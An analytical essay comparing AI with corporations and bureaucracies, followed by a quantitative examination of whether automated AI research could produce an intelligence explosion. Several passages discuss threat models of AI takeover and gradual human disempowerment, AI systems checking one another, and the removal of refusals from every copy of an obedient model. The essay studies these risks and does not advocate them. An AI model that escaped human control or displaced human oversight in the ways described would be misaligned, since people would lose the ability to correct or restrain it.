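In *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk to a computing congress in Leipzig in December 2017, the novelist Charles Stross applied the comparison only to business, describing corporations as slow AI. In Boing Boing's (2017) summary of the talk, corporations show what happens when people build machines that put one kind of growth ahead of every moral consideration. Stross suspected that technology billionaires who fear runaway AI are projecting onto computers what they fear in their own companies. According to Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, he wanted economists and technologists to use the corporation as their template for thinking about AI, and thought the singularity was a subject for sociologists, psychologists and theologians.

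Kuipers (2012), a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, had previously argued that the risk of a singularity or a robot takeover was very small, and that people should pay more attention to corporations, the artificial agents they already live among. He wanted corporations to have clearer rights and responsibilities.

Stross's guess about the billionaires may be right, but it isn't evidence about AI, since people can project worries about their companies onto a machine that is dangerous anyway. The word "slow" also matters, because a company that needs three months to carry out a harmful plan gives regulators, journalists and its own staff three months to find out and object. Much of what people know about controlling corporations depends on having that time.

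People who accept the comparison draw opposite conclusions from it. *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation?*, which introduces a video, describes some who conclude that corporations threaten human values just as a badly designed superintelligence would, and need much tighter control. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argues that the record of corporations so far is a reason to doubt the usual case for AI risk. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* replies that she chose too small an example, because the American and Chinese governments are far more powerful than any company. If the concern is the most powerful AI systems, they should be compared with the most powerful organisations.

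### Limited minds and their summaries

Farrell and Shalizi have worked out the comparison in most detail. They started from a joke among AI researchers, who drew language models, the programs behind chatbots, as shoggoths, the artificial servants that rebel against their makers in a 1931 horror novel by H. P. Lovecraft. Farrell and Shalizi (2023) connected the joke with the fear of a singularity in *Behold the AI Shoggoth*, an essay for *The Economist*. In *On Shoggothim* (2023), a post on his blog, Shalizi explained that they thought the image was apt but that such monsters had existed for a long time. They counted the market system as one, because it also simplifies and reuses what goes on in human minds, and saw language models as a recent and still minor addition. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) then argued in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in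 *Science*, that it is a mistake to discuss such models as intelligent agents at all.

Farrell and Shalizi make the full argument in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026). They start from the work of Herbert Simon, who helped found AI research and also studied how organisations make decisions. Simon thought the world is far more complicated than any person can grasp, so people "satisfice", settling for an option that is good enough instead of finding the best one. They also build institutions that divide a problem among many people and direct each person's attention to a part of it.

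An institution needs coarse-grainings, which are simplified summaries that make a complex reality manageable. Prices, census categories, school grades and inflation figures are all examples. When a tin mine floods, the price of tin rises, and buyers use less without needing to know why. Even macaques use signals of submission to keep track of who would probably win a fight, so they don't have to remember every past encounter. Their troops are small, though, compared with a modern economy, which involves millions of strangers.

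Every coarse-graining loses information, and the loss often benefits somebody. Farrell and Shalizi use the grain trade of nineteenth-century Chicago as an example. Standard grades helped trade by letting merchants buy wheat without inspecting it, but they also let the owners of the elevators that stored farmers' wheat profit by mixing grades. Suppose the top grade allows up to 5% dirt. An owner can buy wheat with 1% dirt at the top price and the same amount with 9% dirt at a low price, mix the two, and sell everything at the top price. The farmers felt cheated but found it hard to explain how, because the system looked technical and the grades were formally correct.

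On this account, AI is a new way of making coarse-grainings. A language model is a summary of an enormous body of text, and people can question that summary in ordinary language. Farrell and Shalizi call it a social technology, meaning a systematic way of reorganising relations among people, because it connects its users with the people who wrote the text, though the users see only a machine. They compare its possible importance with that of markets and bureaucracies. They place it in a "Long Industrial Revolution" that has already lasted two centuries, and decline to predict where it leads.

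### A benefits office

As a hypothetical example, a country pays 300 a month to anyone on a low income who has a dependent child at home, defined as one who sleeps there at least four nights a week. A woman who cleans offices applies. Her grandson stays with her while his mother works night shifts, so he sleeps there three nights one week and five the next.

| Step | The office on paper | With a language model | What gets lost |
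|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | She explains her situation to a clerk | She describes it in her own words, at any hour and in any language | Whatever she doesn't think to mention |
| Form | The clerk writes "3" under nights per week | The model fills in the form from her account | The alternation between three and five |
| Category | The clerk decides that the boy is not a dependent child | The model proposes the category that usually fits such accounts | The reason he stays with her |
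| Rule | No dependent child, so no payment | An ordinary program applies the rule | Any aim of the law that the rule does not express |
| Decision | The clerk sends a standard refusal | The model drafts a refusal in plain language | The clerk's doubts about the case |
| Appeal | Another official reads the file and hears her | The model summarises the file for that official | Details that might have won the appeal |

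The office had automated much of its work before it bought a computer. In a village, someone who knew the family might once have decided whether to help them, and might have disliked the grandmother. The office replaced that person's knowledge with a form and their judgement with a rule, so any trained clerk should now give the same answer without having to know or like her. But a number in a box has also replaced the facts of her life. The ministry then adds up the boxes and counts her as one of thousands of refused claims.

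A language model could reduce some of this loss. The form is short partly because clerks have no time to read long accounts, but a model can read every account in full and could report that the boy's nights average exactly four. The rule still requires a yes or no answer, so somebody has to decide whether an average counts.

The danger lies in unusual cases. Farrell and Shalizi point out that developers train statistical models to do well on average, which means accepting worse results in rare situations for better results in common ones. Suppose that 980 of 1,000 claims are ordinary and 20 are odd, and take these invented success rates:

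| | Ordinary claims decided correctly | Odd claims decided correctly | Mistakes, ordinary | Mistakes, odd | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | 96% | 80% | 39 | 4 | 43 |
| Model | 99% | 50% | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The model makes less than half as many mistakes as the officials overall, but two and a half times as many in the cases of people with unusual lives. A minister who looked only at the total would miss that increase. Appeals matter most to these people, and if the same model summarises their files, it may leave out the same details again.

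Farrell and Shalizi quote Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein, who argue that a human official can use a strange case to rethink what a policy means, whereas an algorithm applies the boundary it learned in training, perhaps with misplaced confidence. Farrell and Shalizi believe language models are not fundamentally different from other algorithms in this respect. That may be too pessimistic, since a model that can read the grandmother's explanation might notice that it doesn't fit, while a program given only the "3" cannot. An office could measure how reliably the model does this by giving it and human officials the same set of odd claims.

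### Language models in the chain of command

Farrell had earlier described more ordinary uses in *The Management Singularity*. Despite the title, the essay predicts nothing like Vinge's event. Surveilled's *AI and the Management Singularity* (2025) sets out its four kinds of use:

- Microtasks, such as turning a pile of messy notes into a table.
- Knowledge maps, which are usable but imperfect summaries of large bodies of information.
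- Organisational "prayer wheels", Farrell's name for the ritual text that every large organisation produces, such as mission statements and management summaries.
- Translation between parts of an organisation that use different language and have different goals.

He thinks that if language models transform organisations, they will do it in the same apparently boring way as filing cabinets and spreadsheets. In the benefits office, a model might translate between the lawyers who defined a dependent child and the clerks who apply the definition. Farrell and Shalizi give a military example in the 2026 paper. The American armed services use such different terms that the Department of Defense runs a programme to standardise them. A model could translate between the services, but some of the differences in wording reflect real differences in how the services operate, and a smooth translation could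 hide these until an operation goes wrong.

In mid-2025 Surveilled saw little sign of radical change in large organisations, where at best some workers were using models for microtasks. It also suggested that even the rituals have a use, since a manager may learn something by writing a report and learns less if a model writes it. Farrell, replying to readers on his newsletter, Programmable Mutter, wrote that models also tend to select against variety, so an organisation that relies on them might become worse at noticing anything new.

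In a 2025 paper that Farrell and Shalizi criticise, Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Seb Krier expect far more from AI. They suggest that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at every kind of decision, could largely overcome the human limits that Simon described. One vast system might do all the tasks of a bureaucracy through a single interface. They accept that a state run this way might be hard to understand and might reduce individual freedom.

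Farrell and Shalizi reply that inefficient staff are only part of what makes bureaucracy frustrating. Public bodies also have conflicting aims that nobody can measure on one scale. They borrow a phrase from the computer scientist Benjamin Recht: "you can't optimize a trade-off." During the Depression, the American agency for public works had to choose between spending that would revive the economy and immediate help for the unemployed. A benefits office has to pay people quickly and also prevent fraud. More computing power does not settle how many honest claimants should wait so that the office can catch a dishonest one.

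Farrell and Shalizi are right that such choices are political. But officials have no objective way to weigh these aims either, and decide by habit, bargaining and orders from above. So the argument doesn't show that software would choose worse than officials do, or that it couldn't replace most of them once somebody had chosen the priorities. The claim that every summary loses information also applies to human summaries, so a machine could still take over the work if it lost less than people do. They are more convincing about what automation would leave unsolved than about how far it can go.

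### An intelligence explosion with many members

James Evans, who co-wrote the 2025 *Science* article, has since moved closer to the language of the singularity. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, published in *Science* in March, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) keep Good's term but reject the idea of one enormous mind improving itself. They expect billions of people to work with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and intelligence to grow "like a city".

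They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence were social. Primates became cleverer as their groups grew, and language let each generation build on the knowledge of the last. Writing, law and bureaucracy then stored this shared intelligence outside individual minds. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts did not understand what they did for the economy, so the system was in that sense cleverer than he was. On this view, bureaucracy was an intelligence explosion, whereas Runciman credits states only with greater power to act.

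Their new evidence comes from models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In an earlier study of two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, Evans and others found that the reasoning often resembled an argument among several people questioning and correcting one another. When the researchers strengthened this conversational pattern, accuracy on hard problems changed, which suggests that the pattern helps cause the better results. Training that rewarded only correct answers also made the pattern more common.

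This result can also support the other side. If one model can hold the whole debate by itself, good reasoning may need several points of view but not several separate minds, and a single machine of the kind Good imagined could supply them all. A crowd of agents could also improve itself very quickly, so describing intelligence as plural doesn't establish how fast it would improve.

Evans and colleagues are more useful on what the comparison implies for controlling AI. Developers mostly train models with human ratings of individual answers. This method, which the paper compares to a parent correcting a child, will not work for billions of agents dealing with one another. Societies rely on roles. A court can function whoever the judge is, because everyone knows what a judge may do. Evans and colleagues want similar roles for AI agents, and they want AI systems in one branch of government to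 check those in another. In the benefits office, a separate system might examine refusals for signs that the main one treats some group unfairly. That would help only if the two systems had different blind spots, which is doubtful if both came from the same developer or were trained on much the same text.

The paper therefore rejects two parts of the technological-event framing. It gives no threshold, since it describes the explosion as "in a very real sense" already here, and it treats the design of institutions as part of the cause. It keeps a weaker form of the remaining claim, that a technology drives the change. Evans's view now also differs from that of his 2025 co-authors, who would not call the models agents.

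### How an institution differs from Good's machine

Most critics of the comparison accept that corporations are powerful. They object that corporations lack the properties that would make a superintelligent machine dangerous.

| | A state or firm | Good's ultraintelligent machine |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Does thousands of tasks at once, each at human pace | Does each task at electronic speed |
| Copying | Founders can copy the structure but must find and train new people | Anyone with the hardware can copy the trained program exactly |
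| Self-redesign | Managers can change the rules but not the brains of the staff | The machine can design a better machine |
| Purpose | Many people with partly conflicting aims | Possibly one aim, which every copy shares |
| Human staff | Needs them every day | May need none, if other machines supply its power and repairs |

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online encyclopedia about AI safety, argues that a firm does best on work it can divide, and that adding people does not make a line of thought any faster or much deeper. Boeing's engineers together can design a far better airliner than any one of them could. But in 2010 a company the size of Microsoft could have done little better at the board game Go than its strongest player, who would have lost to the world champion. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a large crowd of people who voted on each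 move.

AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* notes that Nick Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence, which surpass human intelligence through speed, quality, or many minds working together. Corporations come closest to the third kind, but Bostrom reserves the term "collective superintelligence" for groups much more powerful than any that exist.

Arbital notes that companies are limited in how far they can redesign themselves, because most of what they know how to do is in their employees' heads, which they cannot rewrite. Attempts to improve the organisation often end in more internal regulation. Good wondered whether a very large brain might also become unmanageable, as a firm can. Arbital also doubts that a company has a purpose in the sense that a machine might. Executives may turn down a crime that would profit the company because they would risk prison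 for only part of the gain. Arbital contrasts companies with a paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI that turns everything within reach into paperclips, because even a tobacco company consists of people who would object to becoming paperclips.

This objection succeeds against anyone who says that corporations simply are superintelligences. It is strongest against Kuipers, who calls corporations intelligent agents to turn attention away from robots, and against the argument that AI must be tolerable because corporations have been, which Arbital calls "precedented therefore harmless". It is weaker against Runciman, who never claimed that states are cleverer than people. It is weaker still against Farrell and Shalizi, because they compare what AI and institutions do with information and do not treat either as an agent.

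A better reply is that the two columns of the table, which describe an organisation with human staff and a machine without an organisation, will not stay separate. Once software takes over the organisation's work, the organisation acquires some of the machine's properties. A company whose workers are programs could copy its best engineer a thousand times overnight, run the copies faster than people can think, and replace them with a better version the next month. It would also have what Good's machine lacked, such as a bank account, customers and the right to sign contracts. Publishers Weekly's *The Handover*, a review of Runciman's book, similarly describes AI as an extension of the impersonal life that states and corporations already impose.

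This reply keeps the comparison useful but makes it much less reassuring, because the objections about speed and copying start to apply to the corporation itself.

### Why modest does not mean safe

The comparison with institutions involves modest claims about cause, date and speed, but the harm can still be enormous, as it has been with institutions. Farrell and Shalizi mention Maoist China, where provincial officials exaggerated the harvests, the central government took grain based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. This happened without machines or superintelligence, because people with the power to take the food relied on a false summary. Runciman thinks that if the world ends in nuclear war or environmental collapse, states and corporations will have done it.

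Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend this worry to AI in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people could lose control of their future without a sudden takeover or an AI system that plots against them. They start from the fact that firms have always needed workers and customers, and governments have always needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This need, along with votes and laws, is one reason institutions treat people tolerably well. If AI does the work more cheaply, each firm and government has a reason to replace people, and a reason to fear falling behind if it does not. As the need for people shrinks, so does their bargaining power. Firms can also use their new wealth to influence the laws that might have restrained them.

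The benefits office pays people who cannot work, which is some evidence that states do not look after only those whose labour they need. Pensioners and disabled people vote, have relatives who work, and live under laws that others would defend. But states set up these benefits while they depended heavily on the population as a whole, and nobody knows how well such laws would last in a state that did not. Jedlička's complaint also applies here, since people who see their influence shrinking may organise before they lose it.

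Replacing staff with AI would remove their ability to resist orders. Officials and soldiers can refuse an order, delay it, or tell a journalist about it, and a ruler who needs thousands of them has to take that into account. Dean Ball, who later became the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, described how AI agents could change this in a March 2025 essay that Farrell and Shalizi quote. At present, he wrote, a chief executive's command loses fidelity at every level of management. In future, managers will say "jump", and perhaps millions of AI agents will ask "how high?" in unison. He added that the same tools might give a president the absolute control over the executive branch that some in his party claim for the office.

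Farrell and Shalizi make a "hesitant bet" that a bureaucracy full of language models will be less controllable than critics fear and enthusiasts hope, because nobody can see exactly what the models leave out. Subordinates will also learn to write documents that lead a model to report favorably on them. Some of the fidelity that Ball wants to restore is worth losing, since a local official may know that an order makes no sense in her district.

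Human discretion has a mixed record as a safeguard, however. The Chinese officials who inflated the harvest figures had discretion too, and used it to protect themselves. Many civil services have carried out terrible orders with few refusals. But a large human staff does provide variety. If each of 10,000 officials has a 1% chance of refusing an unlawful order, about a hundred will refuse, and some of those will probably disclose the order. If 10,000 copies of one model receive the same order, nearly all will refuse or nearly all will obey. A developer could train the model to refuse, and it might then be more dependable than any civil service. But whoever controls the model could also remove the refusals from every copy at once, while a government that wanted an obedient civil service would have to replace its staff person by person.

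## Whether automated research can keep speeding itself up

Whether automated research could keep producing better automated engineers depends on the returns to research, meaning how much further progress a given increase in research effort produces. Good assumed high returns, and Chalmers made them an explicit premise. Economists have since written that premise as an equation with two unknown numbers, which people can at least try to measure.

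### A model of the loop

Let A be the quality of AI software, meaning how much work a fixed stock of chips can do with it, and let L be the research effort that goes into improving it. The model is

growth rate of A = k × L^λ × A^(−β)

where k is a constant and the growth rate is a percentage, such as 50% a year.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much added research effort speeds up progress. Doubling the effort doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5. Researchers working in parallel often duplicate each other's work, which lowers λ, so *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls it the "stepping-on-toes parameter".

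The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, they don't get harder to find, and a team of fixed size improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team's yearly percentage improvement halves each time the software doubles in quality.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research and the number of chips stays the same. When the software becomes twice as efficient, twice as many copies can run on those chips, so L doubles whenever A does. Putting A in place of L gives

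growth rate of A = k × A^(λ − β)

Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If β is greater, the software keeps improving, but more and more slowly.

Suppose λ = 1 and the first doubling takes a year. With β = 0.7, each doubling raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.3, or about 1.23, so the next one takes about 0.81 times as long. The total time stays below 1/(1 − 0.812), or about 5.3 years, however many doublings there are. With β = 1.3, each doubling takes about 1.23 times as long as the last, and the total time grows without limit.

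| Doublings of A | Years needed, β = 0.7 | Years needed, β = 1 | Years needed, β = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 5 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 10 | 30 |
| 20 | 5.2 | 20 | 273 |

The columns are hard to tell apart after two doublings, so someone who watched only the start of the process would need very good measurements to know which kind it was. The tenth doubling, however, takes eight weeks in one case and six and a half years in the other.

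A lower λ can reverse the result. If β stays at 0.7 but λ is 0.6, progress slows down. Progress accelerates only if the ratio λ/β is above 1.

The model leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments and the months it takes to train a new system. It holds β constant, though ideas might suddenly become scarce once researchers have used up the good ones. It also doesn't distinguish more minds from better minds, so A could explode while the intelligence of each copy rose much less.

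The model also assumes that AI does all of the work. *Efficiency vs Capability* drops that assumption. In its version, better software makes AI labour cheaper and also shrinks the share of research tasks that only people can do. If that share halved each time A doubled, it might fall from 20% to 10% and then to 5%. The tasks are complements, meaning that a lot of one cannot make up for a shortage of another, so the tasks that only people can do hold back the research until their share becomes very small. The loop could therefore look weak for a long time before it became strong.

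### How fast ideas get harder to find

Past human research gives some information about λ/β. If progress stays steady while ideas get harder to find, growth in research effort must be just offsetting the added difficulty. λ/β is then the number of times A doubled divided by the number of times research effort doubled.

Computer chips are the best-documented case of research getting harder. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, report that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Density grew steadily, by about 35% a year according to the American Economic Association's account of the paper, so each researcher's productivity fell sharply. Bloom and his co-authors found falling research productivity in every industry they looked at. *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, a review of their work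 and other studies, calls the pattern striking.

In the returns model, the eighteenfold rise in chip research effort is evidence for an intelligence explosion, though many critics cite it as evidence against one. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) gives the period for chips as 1971 to 2014. At one doubling every two years, density doubled 21.5 times over that period, while research effort doubled only 4.2 times. The ratio λ/β, the number of density doublings per doubling of research effort, is therefore about 5, and if λ is 1, β is about 0.19. Chip progress stayed steady because the number of researchers rose only 18-fold while density rose about three-million-fold. If each doubling of density had also doubled the number of researchers, progress would have accelerated.

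This calculation depends heavily on the measure of chip progress. If the usefulness of a chip rises only with the fifth root of its density, the same history has about 4.3 doublings of usefulness instead of 21.5, and β comes out close to 1. Chalmers had the same difficulty with measures of intelligence. A loop through chips also needs factories, so it could not run as fast as one through software. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) therefore distinguish separate loops for software, chip technology and chip production.

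The main estimate for software comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) used evidence from several areas of machine learning and computer science to compare how fast AI software had improved with how fast the number of researchers in the field had grown. They concluded that the software had probably improved faster, which puts λ/β above 1. Once AI can do all AI research, they expect progress to speed up at once, because a company could run many times more automated researchers than there are leading human ones today. The feedback loop would then speed it up further. They think dramatically better systems could follow within months, even on a fixed stock of chips.

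The weak point in Eth and Davidson's argument is that they measure research effort by counting researchers. AI companies hired more people in those years, but they also bought far more chips for research. If the chips contributed to the progress, counting only researchers overstates how productive each one was. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tries to correct for this. An automatically generated summary of the post gives growth rates of 1.3 for research compute, 0.85 for labour and 1.1 for software, and weights compute at two-thirds and labour at one-third. Combined research effort then grew at about 1.15, so the return is 1.1/1.15, or just under 1. In a software explosion, however, only labour would grow, and labour has a third of the weight, so the relevant return is about 0.3. The numbers are rough and the summary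 may have misreported some of them, but the correction is reasonable and large enough to reverse Eth and Davidson's conclusion.

Even if λ/β starts above 1, it cannot stay there forever. Dan Oblinger, a reader who commented on their report, compared AI software to circuits for multiplying numbers. Designers made these circuits faster and smaller for years, but each kind of chip has a best possible multiplier, and progress stops as designs approach it. Likewise, any given set of chips must have a best possible program for doing AI research. Oblinger thought the distance to that program might matter more than the speed of the explosion. Nobody knows how much better it is than the first program that can do the job. A tenfold gap would end the explosion after little more than three doublings, while a ten-thousandfold gap would leave room for 13.

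### Thorstad's five objections

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may come close to human intelligence, but he denies that anyone has good reason to expect their intelligence to grow fast enough, and for long enough, to far surpass people's. Even ordinary exponential growth may be too slow. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years.

Thorstad first argues that growth that keeps accelerating over many orders of magnitude is an extraordinary claim, so it needs extraordinary evidence. Showing that such growth is physically possible, or that a few considerations suggest it, isn't enough. The principle is sound, but Thorstad defines an extraordinary claim as one that is improbable before anyone looks at the evidence, and people who disagree about returns to research will also disagree about how improbable this growth is. The objection therefore adds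 little to his other four.

Thorstad's next objection is that good ideas become harder to find, because researchers find the easy ones first. Besides chips, he cites medicines. A billion dollars of research yielded over forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised spending on agricultural research by over 60%, yet the growth of crop yields fell by 15%, so growth per dollar fell by almost half. Thorstad accepts that AI researchers would have some advantages, such as better memories, but says good ideas would be just as scarce for them. He concludes that even a small decline in research productivity would become very large over many rounds of self-improvement.

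This proves that β is above 0, but acceleration requires only that β be below λ. Thorstad defines research productivity as the progress that a fixed amount of research effort produces, but in a software explosion the effort keeps doubling as new ideas get harder to find. His evidence from medicine is more worrying for the optimists than his evidence from chips because productivity fell so steeply, though clinical trials and regulation may have caused some of that decline, and AI software faces less of both.

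The objection about bottlenecks is more serious. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's work can go faster but the rest cannot, the whole algorithm can become at most ten times faster. Speeding up the nine-tenths by a factor of 100 makes the whole 9.2 times faster, and a factor of 1,000 makes it 9.9 times faster. Thorstad also doubts that anyone could speed up mining, factory construction or electricity generation a thousandfold overnight.

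He first says that a single bottleneck would slow self-improvement, but in his summary he says that it would halt an intelligence explosion. The first claim is much easier to defend. Research that ran ten times faster would do a decade's work in a year, an enormous change even if it never accelerated again. Engineers also sometimes manage without the slow component. For example, chip factories limit self-improvement that needs new chips, but software can still improve while running on existing ones.

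Thorstad's fourth objection, about physical limits, also applies mostly to hardware. Packing more transistors onto a chip creates heat that is hard to remove, new plants cost billions of dollars, and the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. These facts rule out infinite growth, but careful supporters don't need growth to be infinite. They are weak evidence about how much software could improve before reaching its own limit.

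Last, he argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. Neil Thompson and colleagues found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil. If this holds generally, exponential growth in intelligence would need even faster growth in computing power.

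This result depends partly on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a lead of 400 points means expected odds of about ten to one, whatever the level of the players. A steady gain in points multiplies the odds at a steady rate, so the same progress is exponential when measured in odds. But the objection is still a serious challenge to the idea that each machine would be much cleverer than the one before. If research effort rose only with the logarithm of A, every doubling of A would add the same amount to L, and progress would eventually slow for any β above 0.

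The returns model avoids this only because doubling efficiency doubles the number of copies, even if no copy is any cleverer. The outcome then depends on λ, or how much a larger group of equally able researchers can achieve, which depends on organisation as much as on intelligence.

Thorstad then applies the objections to two defenders of the intelligence explosion. He says Chalmers's example of Turing covers only the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that the example shows a difference in the ability to design machines, not in intelligence, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but less able to design a computer.

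Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom is more damaging. Bostrom models the growth rate of intelligence as optimization power, the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving a system, divided by recalcitrance, the system's resistance to improvement. In one of his models, recalcitrance falls as the system gets better, and intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 and becomes infinite at 18. Bostrom justified the falling recalcitrance by supposing that computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months while research effort stayed roughly constant, which amounts to assuming that β is 0 in the returns model. Thorstad replies that the effort behind chip progress rose eighteenfold. He is right about the history, but correcting β from 0 to 0.19 still leaves it well below 1. He also needs the claim that intelligence lags far behind hardware to rule out Bostrom's explosion.

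### Chollet and Chiang on minds and their surroundings

François Chollet, who created Keras, a widely used tool for building neural networks, argued against the idea of improving a mind in isolation. In *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), he wrote that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing, a culture and the problems at hand. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Hanson's opponent in the debate about sudden takeoffs, answered him almost line by line in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

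Chollet denied that general intelligence exists. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. He argued that an octopus is good at living as an octopus, and that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days.

Yudkowsky's reply is the stronger argument. He said that the theorem averages over every conceivable world, including worlds in which the past is no guide to the future, and ours is not one of those. His example was a rule for predicting an unfamiliar coin, which puts the chance of heads at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. With no evidence, it gives 50%. After four heads and no tails, it gives 5/6. With enough flips, its estimate approaches the true bias of almost any coin, whereas a program that always gives 73% is right only for coins with that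 bias. In a world with regularities, then, some methods are more general than others. People have walked on the Moon, which no octopus could do, because the habits of reasoning that worked on Earth also worked there.

Chollet also pointed out that children who grow up without human company don't develop normal human abilities, and wrote that a clever person raised in the jungle would be "but a hairless ape". He added that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world. He inferred that better brains alone would achieve little, just as speeding up one conveyor belt doesn't increase a factory's output.

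Yudkowsky answered that human brains evolved where other people were always present, so there was no selection pressure for them to work without company. It doesn't follow that a machine would need the same upbringing, or that any upbringing it did need would be slow. He also argued that people differ too little to show what a much better brain could do. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than other people's. Judging a much better brain by the most gifted humans would be like concluding that humans can't build rockets because the cleverest chimpanzee can't.

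His favourite counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games, and surpassed all human players in three days. This refutes the claim that a machine must absorb a culture before it can go beyond it. But Go has exact rules, and a computer can play millions of games against itself and determine with certainty who won each one. Most research results can't be checked as easily or reliably. An AI researcher can think of a better training method quickly, but usually has to train a model to find out if it works.

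The novelist Ted Chiang reached a conclusion close to Chollet's in "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter", an essay in *The New Yorker* in March 2021. Olsen reports in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* that Chiang thought the idea of an intelligence explosion became less plausible the more closely one examined its assumptions. Chiang accepted that recursive self-improvement happens, but "at the level of human civilization as a whole". *Until Its Time Comes*, a reply to the essay, quotes this passage and mostly accepts it. In Chiang's view, people improve their tools and knowledge together over generations, but no individual mind improves itself.

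Chollet made the same point when he wrote that civilisation, not any individual, would build a superhuman AI. He argued that no human can build one alone, so no AI could build its successor alone. But the returns model doesn't assume an AI working alone. A data centre could hold a million copies that divide the work, keep records and build on one another's results, as a civilisation does. Chiang and Chollet are right that such a group would need institutions and tools as well as intelligence. For their objection to hold, they would also have to show that the group would need centuries to develop them, even though it could start from everything people have already written.

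Chollet also argued that scientific progress has been only linear, even though civilisation has long been improving its own problem-solving. In his view, physics advanced about as far between 1950 and 2000 as it had between 1900 and 1950. He blamed bottlenecks and the growing effort needed to communicate, and suggested that a brain with smarter parts would have more trouble coordinating them.

Yudkowsky largely agreed about recent science, but blamed bureaucracies for getting in their own way. He also cited the exponential growth of world output as a counterexample to the general claim that self-improving systems cannot grow exponentially. Neither piece of evidence settles much about an automated loop. The population and the number of researchers grew along with world output, so its growth doesn't show how the loop behaves when only one input increases. Slow progress in physics is consistent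 with a high β in physics, but is little evidence about β in software.

Yudkowsky's reply about coordination comes from *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, his 2013 paper on how much extra ability comes from extra investment in thinking. A larger brain has drawbacks, so natural selection should enlarge it only while the benefits of a bit more brain outweigh them. Human ancestors' brains kept growing for the last few million years. Yudkowsky infers that extra brain became more valuable over that time, presumably because the brain's "software" was improving as well. If smarter parts had created ever greater coordination problems, brains should have stopped growing sooner.

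The argument is ingenious but indirect. Brains would also have grown if they had become easier to feed, or if people needed larger ones just to keep up with clever rivals. Natural selection also responds to surviving offspring, which is very different from skill at designing minds. The evidence counts against a general law that bigger brains run into diminishing returns, but it doesn't give a value for β.

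Elsewhere in the reply, Yudkowsky did give some numbers when disputing Chollet's claim that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. He guessed that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster but their computers stayed the same, progress might speed up only 50-fold, and that making the computers a thousand times faster instead would speed it up at most fivefold. If the first guess held at every scale, λ would be about 0.57, since 1,000^0.57 is about 50, and research would accelerate only if β were lower than that. He therefore rebuts Chollet's claim, but by his own guess a β of 0.7 would be enough to stop the acceleration.

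### Chips as well as ideas

Researchers have to test their ideas, and in AI a test often means training a model on thousands of chips. If a company gets a million automated researchers but no more chips, most of the researchers may be stuck waiting for their experiments to run. Whether this would stop an intelligence explosion depends on how well thinking can substitute for experiments. Careful researchers might choose better experiments, or learn from small ones what others learn from large ones.

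Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, add this to the returns model. In place of L alone, they put a combination of research compute K and labour L:

F = (γKᵃ + (1 − γ)Lᵃ)^(1/a), with a = (σ − 1)/σ

The formula belongs to the same family as the one Hanson used to join his growth modes. γ (gamma) sets the weight of compute, and σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements, like cooks and ovens, when it is below 1. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ). The table keeps K fixed and gives both inputs equal weight.

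| Labour multiplied by | Research effort if σ = 0.5 | If σ = 1 | If σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 | 2.0 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 1,000 | 2.0 times | 32 times | 266 times |

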